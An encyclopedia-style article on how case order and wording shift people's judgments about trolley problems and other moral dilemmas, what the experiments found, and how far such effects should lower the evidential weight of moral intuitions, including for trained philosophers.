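# Framing and order effects in moral intuitions, and how far they should change credences in moral theories

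## How judgments about cases are used to weigh moral theories

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers test a theory largely by comparing what it implies about particular cases, often invented ones, with the verdicts that strike them as correct. Since the 1990s, experimenters have found that people's verdicts shift with the order and wording of the cases. These shifts matter to anyone who uses such verdicts as evidence for or against a moral theory.

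A moral intuition is a judgment about a moral question that seems right to a person without being inferred from other beliefs. Many philosophers compare intuitions with perceptual appearances. A stick half under water looks bent, which is some reason to think it is bent, but anyone who knows about refraction will reject that conclusion. Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, describes moral inquiry in the same way. People start with intuitions, look for the theory that best explains them, and may end up rejecting some of them. Bedke quotes the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics".

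Experimenters can observe only the answer a person gives about a case, such as a yes or no or a number on a scale. That answer may differ from the person's intuition, which is how the case strikes them. Bedke points out that a convinced consequentialist may still feel that it is wrong to cut up an unwilling healthy patient whose organs would save five others, yet follow the theory and deny that it is wrong. Strictly speaking, experimental results about "intuitions" are therefore results about judgments.

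### The trolley cases

Most of the cases in this research derive from a runaway tram in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one man. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices exchange one life for five, and Foot wanted to know why hardly anyone hesitates to steer the tram while most people are appalled at the idea of framing the man.

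Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by and added a footbridge. Experimenters now mainly use four versions, which Schwitzgebel's *How Subtly Do Philosophers Analyze* (2013) sets out side by side. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a dead-end side track, where it will kill one. In Push, also known as Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a hiker with a heavy backpack, and can save the five only by shoving the hiker into the trolley's path. In Drop, the hiker is again on the bridge, but the bystander pulls a lever to open a trapdoor under him instead of shoving him. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track curves back and rejoins the main one. The trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track, and if he weren't there, it would run round the loop and kill the five.

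One of Thomson's arguments shows how a case can test a principle. The principle, which she took from Foot's discussion, is that killing one person is worse than letting five die. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing lets five die, so if the principle is true, the bystander may not throw the switch. Thomson judged that he may, and concluded that the principle is false. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the verdict about Switch, and a reader who does not share that verdict has no reason to give up the principle. Thomson later changed her mind about the verdict. Alison McIntyre notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* that Thomson argued in 2008 that the bystander would be wrong to turn the trolley.

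### What the rival theories predict

On a simple consequentialist theory, the right act is the one with the best outcome. One death is a better outcome than five in all four cases, so the right act in each is to save the five. It does not matter whether the agent uses a lever or his hands, or how the track is laid out.

According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The traditional Catholic version never permits killing an innocent person as a means. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, which McIntyre quotes, permits an act with both good and bad effects if it meets four conditions. The act must be good or morally neutral in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the reason for allowing the harm must be serious enough. Switch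 arguably meets all four, since the five survive because the trolley leaves their track, and its hitting somebody else contributes nothing to their rescue. Push fails the third condition because the five survive only if the trolley hits the hiker.

Thomson proposes testing whether a plan uses its victim by asking whether the plan would still work if the victim vanished just before the agent acted. It would in Switch, but not in the other three cases.

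| Case | Does the plan need the victim's body? | Does the agent touch him? | Simple consequentialism | Doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | Right | Permissible, if five lives are reason enough |
| Loop | Yes | No | Right | Wrong, or at least worse than Switch |
| Drop | Yes | No | Right | Wrong, or at least worse than Switch |
| Push | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong, or at least worse than Switch |

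Most people approve of intervening in Switch and disapprove of it in Push, according to the summary of earlier work in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025). That pair of verdicts fits double effect and clashes with simple consequentialism. Approval in both cases is evidence for consequentialism over double effect. Most of the evidence comes from the verdict on Push, because both theories would lead us to expect approval in Switch. Disapproval in Switch would count against consequentialism more than against double effect, because some of the strictest defenders of double effect deny that it permits turning the trolley.

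Drop and Loop help show what the verdict on Push is evidence for. People might recoil from Push because it involves laying hands on someone, which has nothing to do with the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, therefore gave half of their participants Drop instead of Push, because the two cases differ in physical contact but not in whether the death is a means. Loop is a bigger problem for the doctrine. Thomson thought it incredible that an extra stretch of track could make a major moral difference, and judged that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop too. If she is right, using someone's body to save five is sometimes permissible. Believers in the doctrine seem to agree with her more often than the doctrine allows. In the survey that Schwitzgebel reports, only 18% of the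 philosophers who said that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect had rated Loop worse than Switch.

It is also partly unclear what the doctrine implies about Push. Strictly, the agent needs only a heavy object in the trolley's path, and his plan would work just as well if the hiker survived. Foot mocked this kind of defence by imagining cave explorers who blow up a companion stuck in the exit and then claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. She thought any sensible version of the doctrine must count a harm as intended when it is close enough to what the agent aims at, but there is no agreed measure of "close enough". The philosopher Joshua Knobe also found, in work McIntyre discusses, that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it. If someone classes the hiker's death as a means because Push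 already seems wrong to them, the doctrine has not explained their verdict.

Other theories besides double effect also condemn Push. Foot ended her paper by favoring an account on which the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Thomson proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided the means do not themselves violate that person's rights, and shoving him off a bridge does violate them. The common verdict on Push is therefore better evidence against simple consequentialism than for any particular rival, and it is almost no help in choosing between double effect and Thomson's proposal.

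Where a verdict came from also matters. According to a post on moral dilemmas in the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, philosophers who call themselves consequentialists are more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save others than deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best outcome. The consequentialists' intuitions may have led them to their theory, but if the theory shaped their answers, those answers are not independent evidence for it.

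### Credence, and how evidence changes it

Few of these considerations are decisive, so a reasonable person may well be unsure which theory is true. Philosophers describe such a person as dividing credence among the theories, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in consequentialism, 0.3 in a theory that includes the doctrine of double effect, and 0.2 in everything else.

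Credences in moral theories matter in practice because people have to act before the theoretical disputes are settled. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who faces a trolley problem with credence split evenly between classical utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism that counts only welfare) and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. One proposal is to follow the theory with the highest credence, in which case a small change near an even split can reverse the decision. Another is to weight the stakes under each theory by its credence and add the results, so any change in credence alters the total. This requires a common scale for the stakes, and it is not at all clear that rival theories share one. Some philosophers reject this whole approach and hold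 that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever the person believes about them. They can still use credences to state how well the evidence supports each theory.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio between the credences in two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

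The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Take double effect against simple consequentialism, with these two as the only candidates, and let the evidence be that Push strikes a person as wrong. The numbers are invented:

- Before: odds of 1 to 1. The verdict has probability 0.8 if double effect is true and 0.2 if consequentialism is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
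- After: odds of 1 × 4, or 4 to 1. Credence in double effect rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

A ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged. The ratio for approval of Switch is roughly 1, because we would expect that approval under either theory.

The evidence in the example is that Push *seems* wrong to somebody. If the evidence were that Push *is* wrong, it would refute simple consequentialism, which implies that Push is right. The theory keeps some credence because there is a 0.2 chance that Push would seem wrong to the person even if it were right. The person may be squeamish about shoving people, or may have heard a version of the story that described the killing more vividly than the rescue. Anything that makes false verdicts more common brings the ratio of the two probabilities closer to 1. However, Bayes' rule does not supply these probabilities, and in ethics no one can estimate them by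 checking a sample of verdicts against known correct answers.

### Framing effects and how experimenters measure them

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a difference in presentation that is assumed to be morally irrelevant. Someone has to decide that the difference is irrelevant, because the experiment does not establish this.

Wording effects are framing effects that come from describing the same facts in different words. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) cites an experiment with the Switch case in which people were more inclined to agree with pulling the lever when the text described it as saving the five than as killing the one. Readers of both texts knew that five would live and one would die.

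An order effect is a change in the judgment of a case that results from which other cases came before it. In the standard example, people tend to approve of Switch when they see it first and to approve of it less when they have just judged Push. Psychologists also study the order of facts within a single story, such as whether readers learn of a man's intention before or after the harm he caused. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) distinguishes this from the influence of one case on the next, and "order effect" here refers only to the influence between cases.

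Experimenters can detect either kind of effect by comparing different people under each frame (a between-subjects design) or the same people under both frames (a within-subjects design). Many studies combine the two. Troop and Lagnado asked 199 people to act as the judge in two applications by hospital patients who wanted to end their lives there and donate their organs. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other depression. Everyone decided both applications, so the comparison between patients was within-subjects. Half began with one patient and half with the other, so the comparison between orders was between-subjects.

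What a study can show about framing depends on whether each person sees one wording or both. Suppose that 70% of one group approve of an act under "save" wording and 50% of another group approve under "kill" wording. With random assignment and large enough groups, the wording is the likely cause of the gap, but the study hasn't observed any individual change their answer. Showing both versions to the same people would reveal individual changes, but people may notice that only the wording differs and repeat their first answer to be consistent, which hides the effect. Order effects are even harder to study within one person, because someone who has already judged Switch can't judge it again as a new case.

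Suppose someone condemns Switch just after condemning Push, but would have approved of Switch had it come first. The verdict they use in Bayes' rule then depends partly on the order of the cases. Consulting professionals does not obviously avoid this problem, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and wording change philosophers' judgments too. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument Demaree-Cotton examines, concludes that intuitions subject to framing provide no justification without independent confirmation. But credence comes in degrees, and a verdict can lose some of its force as evidence without losing all of it. The remaining question is how much less a verdict should change a credence when presentation affects the verdict.

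## What the experiments on ordinary people found

Experiments on how order changes moral judgments began with Petrinovich and O'Neill's *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996). In their first study, participants decided dilemmas in which one group of people or another had to die. Half read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. The "saving" and "killing" versions of Switch mentioned earlier come from this work. The second study varied the order of the dilemmas. Order changed the answers when all the dilemmas in a series were of one kind, but it had no major effect in two other series.

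Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed these figures case by case. One of the series with no major order effect contained Switch and two medical cases, in which a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy person. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the series made up entirely of trolley cases, ratings of Switch again shifted with order, while ratings of Push did not. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested whether order altered the pattern of answers across a whole series, which can miss a shift in a single case. But comparing many cases one at a time will also produce some differences by chance. The reanalysis is most useful as a source of predictions for new experiments. Approval of Switch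 should fall after a case that people condemn, while ratings of the condemned case should stay the same.

### Switch moves, and Push hardly does

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, gave both cases to 62 law students in Italy. Thirty-five read Switch first and 27 read Push first. Turning the trolley was morally acceptable to 94% of those who read Switch first and 78% of those who read Push first. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% of those who read Switch first and 48% of those who read Push first.

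These percentages come from very few people. Two of the 35 students who were given the cases in one order rejected turning the trolley, as did six of the 27 who were given them in the other. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that responses to Push were stable is no stronger, since a real shift of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups this small.

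Other answers from the same students moved further. The share who thought turning the trolley was morally obligatory fell from 34% to 11% after Push, and the share who said turning it meant intentionally killing the person on the side track rose from 29% to 59%. The second change matters for the doctrine of double effect, which depends on whether the agent intends the death. The order of the cases affected how these students classified the death as well as whether they approved of causing it. Their general opinions did not move in the same way, and at the end 74% of each group said that intentionally killing someone differs morally from letting someone die.

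Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They expected a larger effect if each case on the path from Push to Switch closely resembled the one before it. In all five of their cases, a runaway train is heading for three workers, and a railway employee called Karl can save them, but doing so would kill one person. Three of the cases, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, lie between Push and Switch. Fifty people, with an average age of 23, judged all five cases, half starting with Push and half with Switch. They rated whether Karl should act on a scale from 1 to 6, and a rating of 3 or below counted as disagreement. Another 100 students had each judged one case. The table gives the percentage who disagreed with the action.

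| Case | Judged alone (20 people per case) | Series starting with Switch (25 people) | Series starting with Push (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

Here the order reversed the majority verdict on Switch. When it came first, 68% agreed that Karl should turn the train, and when it came last, 68% disagreed. Answers to Push were almost the same in both positions. The reversal happened because disagreement, unlike agreement, tended to carry over to the following cases. Of the twenty people who began by rejecting Push, only three had changed to agreement by the time they reached Switch. Of the seventeen who began by approving of Switch, eleven had changed to disagreement by the time they reached Push.

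The table also shows how imprecise these figures are. Neither the people who judged Switch alone nor those who judged it first in a series had seen another case, yet 15% of one group and 32% of the other disagreed. Order cannot explain that gap of 17 points, which must come from the small samples or from differences in how the researchers recruited and tested people. The gap of 36 points between the two series is too large to dismiss in this way, but the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The instructions asked for a moral answer, but the question after each case was only whether Karl should perform the action, and Demaree-Cotton suspects that some participants began answering a more general question about what to do.

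O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, used a much larger sample of 740 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants judged Switch, Loop and Push, among other cases, either in that order or in reverse, on a scale from 1 to 9 on which higher numbers meant stronger disapproval. Averaged over the different forms of the question, disapproval of Switch was about 3.1 when it came first and 4.1 when it came last, while disapproval of Push was about 5.5 and 5.1 respectively. Disapproval of Push therefore seems to have shifted slightly too, towards the milder verdicts that people had just given. A shift that small is barely distinguishable from chance even with several hundred people in each order, so experiments with 25 or 35 people per group were unlikely to detect it. Order seems to affect judgments of Push much less than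 judgments of Switch, but it may still have some effect.

Judgments of Loop shifted most in this study. Average disapproval was about 3.0 when Loop followed Switch and 4.9 when it followed Push. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) also reported an effect of this kind in *Putting the Trolley in Order*. In Demaree-Cotton's summary, 34% of those who had just judged Switch disagreed that it was permissible to redirect the trolley in Loop, compared with 56% of those who had just judged Push. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* distinguishes this "Loop effect" from a "Switch effect", which is a difference between judgments of Switch after Push and judgments of Switch on its own. Because everyone in the Loop comparison had seen an earlier case, the result does not show whether judging Push makes people harsher about Loop, judging Switch makes them more lenient,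 or both.

Thomson's argument from Loop against the doctrine of double effect depends on her verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley. People who read Switch before Loop are more likely to share that verdict than people who read Push first. Liao and colleagues argue that this order effect undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence.

### Order effects outside the trolley cases

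Trolley cases are unusual because somebody dies whatever the agent does. In 1996 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron published experiments on more ordinary wrongs, one of which Demaree-Cotton describes in detail. Nick is selling a Mazda from a year in which a manufacturing defect makes a third of the cars break down at 50,000 miles. His car has done 40,000. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, and Nick lies. Participants rated his behavior in three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who started with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend, who more often rated the two lies as equally bad.

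Haidt and Baron also found a larger order effect on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, a question that divides moral theories. When the omission came first, 80% judged the act to be worse, and when the act came first, 50% did. In both comparisons, people were more likely to treat the two versions alike if they started with the one that more people consider worse. This resembles the trolley results, in which people who see Push first judge Switch more harshly. However, the percentages only compare two ratings, so they do not show which rating changed.

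Five studies of legal decisions by Troop and Lagnado (2025), with 1,023 participants in all, complicate the pattern. In one study, participants considered applications from two hospital patients who wanted to die and donate their organs. When the patient with multiple sclerosis came first, 62% granted the application, but only 39% did so after deciding the case of the patient with depression. This matches Switch and Push. But approval for the patient with depression also fell, from 21% when that case came first to 9% when it came second. Considering the more acceptable case first made people, if anything, harsher about the less acceptable one.

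The next two studies found a stronger effect in that direction. Participants acted as jurors in the trial of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice while he sleeps. In the other, all three men draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. In the apprentice case, 71% of jurors convicted when they judged it first, and 82% did when they judged it after the lottery case. That difference was borderline statistically significant, but jurors clearly rated the defense as less reasonable after judging the lottery case, at 36.2 out of 100 compared with 51.5. A further study with new participants found a larger difference in convictions, from 71% when the apprentice case came first to 92% when it came second. Verdicts in the lottery case did not change significantly with order.

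Wiegmann and colleagues had proposed that order effects occur when a harsh verdict spreads to a case that people would otherwise judge less harshly. The sailor results do not fit this proposal, because a lenient verdict on one case made people harsher about the other. In both the trolley and legal experiments, judgments of one case in each pair shift much more than judgments of the other. For a new pair, it is hard to predict which judgment will shift and in which direction. People also cannot reliably report whether order has affected their own judgments. In the first sailor study, 61% of jurors said that the earlier case had not influenced them.

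The order of questions about a single event can also matter. Leloup and colleagues gave people stories about everyday harms, such as falls and food poisoning, and asked how wrong an action was and how much punishment it deserved. Answering the question about wrongness first changed people's answers about punishment, but answering the question about punishment first did not change their answers about wrongness.

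### Wording effects

The best-known wording effect comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs are the same in both descriptions. In the "saved" group, 72% chose the first program, compared with 22% in the "die" group.

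This result is often cited in discussions of moral intuition, but participants were asked which program they favored, not which was morally right. Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her survey of moral framing effects for that reason.

Changes to the wording of a moral question have had much smaller effects. O'Hara and colleagues asked 740 participants to rate whether acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with each participant seeing only one of these words. For half of them, "morally" came before the word. Across 15 stories, average disapproval on the nine-point scale was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered it from 5.76 to 5.57. Changing the order of the three trolley cases had a larger effect than either change in wording, raising average disapproval across the three from 3.73 to 4.90.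 Even the small differences between words need not be framing effects in the strict sense, because the words differ in meaning. Someone can sensibly think that an act was wrong but that the agent was not much to blame.

A 2008 experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her survey, raises a similar question. In it, 65% of participants said that turning the trolley was permissible when the bystander in Switch was "you", compared with 90% when he was "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that the difference between "you" and "John" is morally irrelevant. People know a lot about their own motives and abilities, and about how they would feel afterwards, but they know none of this about John.

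### How large wording effects are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives the most comprehensive estimate, combining 146 published experiments with 49,564 participants in total. In each experiment, researchers described the same options in positive terms, such as lives saved, or in negative terms, such as lives lost. In the experiments that gave the two wordings to different people, the average effect was d = 0.50.

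The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person within a group. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the wording that favors an option will rate it higher half the time when d is 0, and about 64% of the time when d is 0.5. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, a d of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 61% saying yes under one wording and 39% under the other. On the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result of 72% against 22% is a d of about 1.2. In the meta-analysis, unmodified versions of their problem averaged 0.55, less than half of that.

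The average of 0.50 is probably too high. A small experiment produces a statistically significant result only if the effect it observes is large. If journals prefer significant results, small experiments that found weak effects will be missing from the literature, and the published average will exaggerate the effect. McDonald and colleagues found two signs of this bias. Few small experiments reported weak effects, and suspiciously many results lay right at the conventional threshold of significance. They corrected for the bias with trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are spread evenly around the average. It added 93 studies, and the estimate fell to 0.22. At that size, the evenly divided question would get about 55% under one wording and 45% under the other.

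The corrected figure of 0.22 rests on the assumption that missing studies caused the uneven spread. But small experiments may also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as stronger contrasts in wording. The corrected figure is therefore only a rough estimate, though a better guide than 0.50.

Both figures also come mostly from one problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions of it (with a different catastrophe or different numbers of lives, for example), and only 36 from other scenarios. The modified versions averaged 0.53, but all scenarios except the original, including the modified versions, averaged 0.46, so the other scenarios must have shown weaker effects than the disease problem. But the effect does not seem to be limited to students or to questions of life and death. Students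 averaged 0.52 and other people 0.46, while scenarios with lives at risk averaged 0.51 and those without 0.43, and neither difference was statistically significant.

McDonald and colleagues excluded order effects, along with experiments on people's moods and on choices that affect only the chooser. Their estimate therefore doesn't show how far seeing Push first shifts judgments of Switch, or how much selective publication has inflated the reported order effects.

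### Judging cases separately or side by side

Order experiments show people one case after another, whereas *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared judging two actions separately with judging them side by side. One action killed a person directly and saved many others, while the other killed a person indirectly and saved only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them together. The reversal appeared both when different people used the two methods and when the same people used both. There were six studies with 719 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans for five of the studies in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

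How participants answered also mattered. In a matching task, people adjust one of two options until the two seem equal. In this task, participants more often favored the direct killing that saved many people than they did when choosing between the actions or rating them.

Separate ratings fit theories on which the manner of killing counts for a lot, while joint ratings fit theories that give more weight to the number of lives saved. If a philosopher tests consequentialism against people's verdicts, the result may therefore depend on which method they use. It isn't obvious which method, if either, distorts people's judgments. Seeing two actions together makes it easier to compare the number of lives saved, which many theories count as morally relevant.

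### Why framing effects have lasted when many priming effects have not

Around the time of the early trolley experiments and for some years afterwards, social psychologists also reported that incidental features of people's surroundings, such as a hot coffee in their hand or a dirty desk, could noticeably change their moral judgments. Researchers call these priming effects. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that many of them failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis that found that bad smells and cleaning products influenced moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed.

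Knobe thinks that the priming and framing literatures describe different phenomena. Priming effects would require judgments to be so unstable that almost anything could change them. A framing effect requires only that people have firm but conflicting intuitions about two descriptions of the same case. People who read both versions of the disease problem can feel drawn to the safe program in one and the gamble in the other, even when they recognize that both versions offer the same programs. A simpler difference is that participants in a framing experiment have to read the wording to answer, whereas participants in a priming experiment can ignore the desk.

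The evidence that framing effects exist is much better than the evidence about their size, as the fall from 0.50 to 0.22 shows. Several researchers found the order effect on Switch without looking for it, which is somewhat reassuring. Wiegmann and colleagues list two such cases. In a 2009 study of people's explicit moral commitments, Tania Lombrozo noticed that her participants approved less of Switch after Push. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon found a marginal effect of the same kind in 2006, using cases equivalent to Switch and Push. O'Hara and colleagues also found the effect, though they were mainly interested in wording. Journals had no reason to accept or reject these papers because of their order effects, so selective publication is a less likely explanation for those effects.

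## Whether philosophical training protects against these effects

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and presumably few had much training in ethics. Philosophers who rely on verdicts about cases can therefore reply that the experimenters tested the wrong people. This reply is called the expertise defence. Its proponents accept that order and wording shift ordinary people's judgments, but deny that this shows much about people who have spent years thinking about such cases.

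The defence is often made by analogy, and Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* examines the two best-known analogies. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig compares philosophy with mathematics. Untrained people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series, but nobody concludes that mathematicians should distrust theirs. Timothy Williamson compares philosophy with physics. Physicists do not stop their research to investigate their own laboratory skills just because undergraduates are bad at experiments. He grants that laboratory standards are probably higher than standards for thought experiments, but thinks it would be foolish to change an established method without serious evidence that the change would improve the discipline.

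In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini says that Thomas Grundmann also puts the burden of proof on the critics. He and others name skills that training might sharpen, such as noticing ambiguity in a description or seeing which details of a case matter. If philosophers have these skills, their verdicts ought to shift less than other people's, and experimenters can check whether they do. The analogies are meant to show that evidence about novices is poor evidence about professionals, and they yield no such definite prediction.

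### Is ethics like mathematics or physics?

Jesper Ryberg, whose objections Rini answers, argued that ethics lacks two features of fields with real experts, such as mathematics and chess. First, beginners in those fields have only vague intuitions, if any, about a difficult proof or chess position, whereas people with no training in ethics have strong and immediate intuitions about difficult moral cases. Philosophers' intuitions therefore do not seem to come from their training. Second, mathematicians and chess players can find out whether an intuition was right, because the proof turns out to be valid or not and somebody wins the game. A philosopher who rejects a theory for its counterintuitive implications does not later learn whether the rejection was correct.

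Rini concedes, for the sake of argument, that this may rule out the analogy with mathematics. But untrained people also readily predict how objects will move, diagnose their own illnesses and declare defendants guilty, and physics, medicine and law still have experts. This seems a good answer to Ryberg's point about beginners. She answers the point about checking by arguing that physicists and doctors also justify each observation or principle by how well it fits with the others. Moral philosophers do something similar when they adjust intuitions and principles to each other until they cohere, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

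That answer is less convincing. A doctor can see whether the patient recovers, and a physicist can see where a ball lands. Rini acknowledges such checks and replies that they may not be fully independent of theory. Even so, their results regularly differ from what the expert expected. A philosopher's moral judgments could fit together well and all share the same bias, and no comparable check would expose it.

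She concludes only that the analogies help settle who has to produce evidence, and that critics would do better to test philosophers directly than to argue about the comparison with chess.

### What a test would have to show

Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes mastery from immunity. Defenders might claim that experts have mastery, meaning that their intuitions are far better than other people's across their whole field, or only that they have immunity, meaning that their intuitions are less sensitive to irrelevant influences.

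Mastery makes a large difference in chess, where an average club player has well under a 1% chance of beating an average international master. Chess players also train on thousands of positions with quick and reliable feedback, which philosophers do not get on their verdicts about cases. Horvath argues that if philosophers had this kind of mastery, their verdicts would at least differ greatly from laypeople's, and in the studies he surveys they usually do not. But experts would also agree with laypeople if most laypeople already judged the cases correctly. Mastery is hard to establish or rule out, because nobody can score moral verdicts the way chess results are scored. Immunity to framing and order effects is much easier to test, because an experimenter can compare how far philosophers' and laypeople's verdicts shift without knowing which verdicts are true.

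### Order effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and people outside academia. Participants judged pairs of cases in one order or the other. The pairs included trolley cases, cases of moral luck (such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody), and cases contrasting doing harm with allowing it (such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own).

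Rini thinks this result is odd enough to cast doubt on the experiment. Ethicists have known and taught the trolley cases for years, and some have published on them. They would naturally report the opinion they already hold, which the order of cases in a questionnaire cannot affect. This would be true even if they had been as suggestible as anyone when they first met the cases.

She considers four explanations of why some philosophers' answers shifted anyway. Some participants may have exaggerated their qualifications or never studied the cases. Some may have answered too quickly to recognize the cases. Others may never have made up their minds, and picked an answer only because they had to. In a separate survey of professional philosophers, only 47.9% gave a plain answer about whether to turn the trolley, while the rest chose options such as "leaning toward" one answer. Finally, some philosophers'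 opinions may change from one occasion to the next without their noticing.

In Rini's view, only this last possibility would damage the expertise defence. Its defenders claim reliability for what Rawls called considered judgments, which are attentive, confident and stable over time, and need not claim it for every answer on a form. She also cites Jennifer Cole Wright's 2010 study of non-philosophers, in which order had less effect on judgments people were confident about. If philosophers can likewise tell which of their intuitions are shaky, they can avoid building theories on those.

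Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study bears on most of these explanations. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, which makes false credentials less likely, although recipients could forward the invitation. The sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). To discourage hasty answers, they told half the participants to weigh arguments on both sides and consider how they would respond to variants or other descriptions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. At the end, philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect said whether they were experts on them and whether they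 had held a stable opinion before the study.

Across all respondents, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so it crossed the neutral midpoint of the scale. The other cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. Push went from 5.5 in first position to 5.2 in second, and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. Because Switch moved towards whatever case came before it, the order also changed how many people gave both cases the same rating:

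| Who gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophers specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

A philosopher who accepts double effect has a reason to rate Push and Drop as worse than Switch. Whether ethicists drew that distinction depended heavily on which case they read first. The shift was 30 points among ethics specialists and 10 among other philosophers. This is only weak evidence that specialization increases order effects, because the comparison included just 99 specialists, it was one of many, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

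Order affected answers just as much in the reflective group, even though people in that group took about twice as long and were less likely to rate the two cases equally. Order effects were also not detectably smaller among the 77% of philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said their opinions had been stable, or the 20% who claimed expertise.

These findings weaken Rini's more innocent explanations but do not rule them out. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion may not have had one, and they were asked only after they had seen the cases. A philosopher can also be certain that turning the trolley is permissible but unsure whether to rate it a 3 or a 4. Comparisons among philosophers could detect only fairly large differences. Rini suggested questioning the same philosophers twice, recording their confidence, and letting them answer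 that they were not sure. Horvath's 2022 survey of the field lists no such study.

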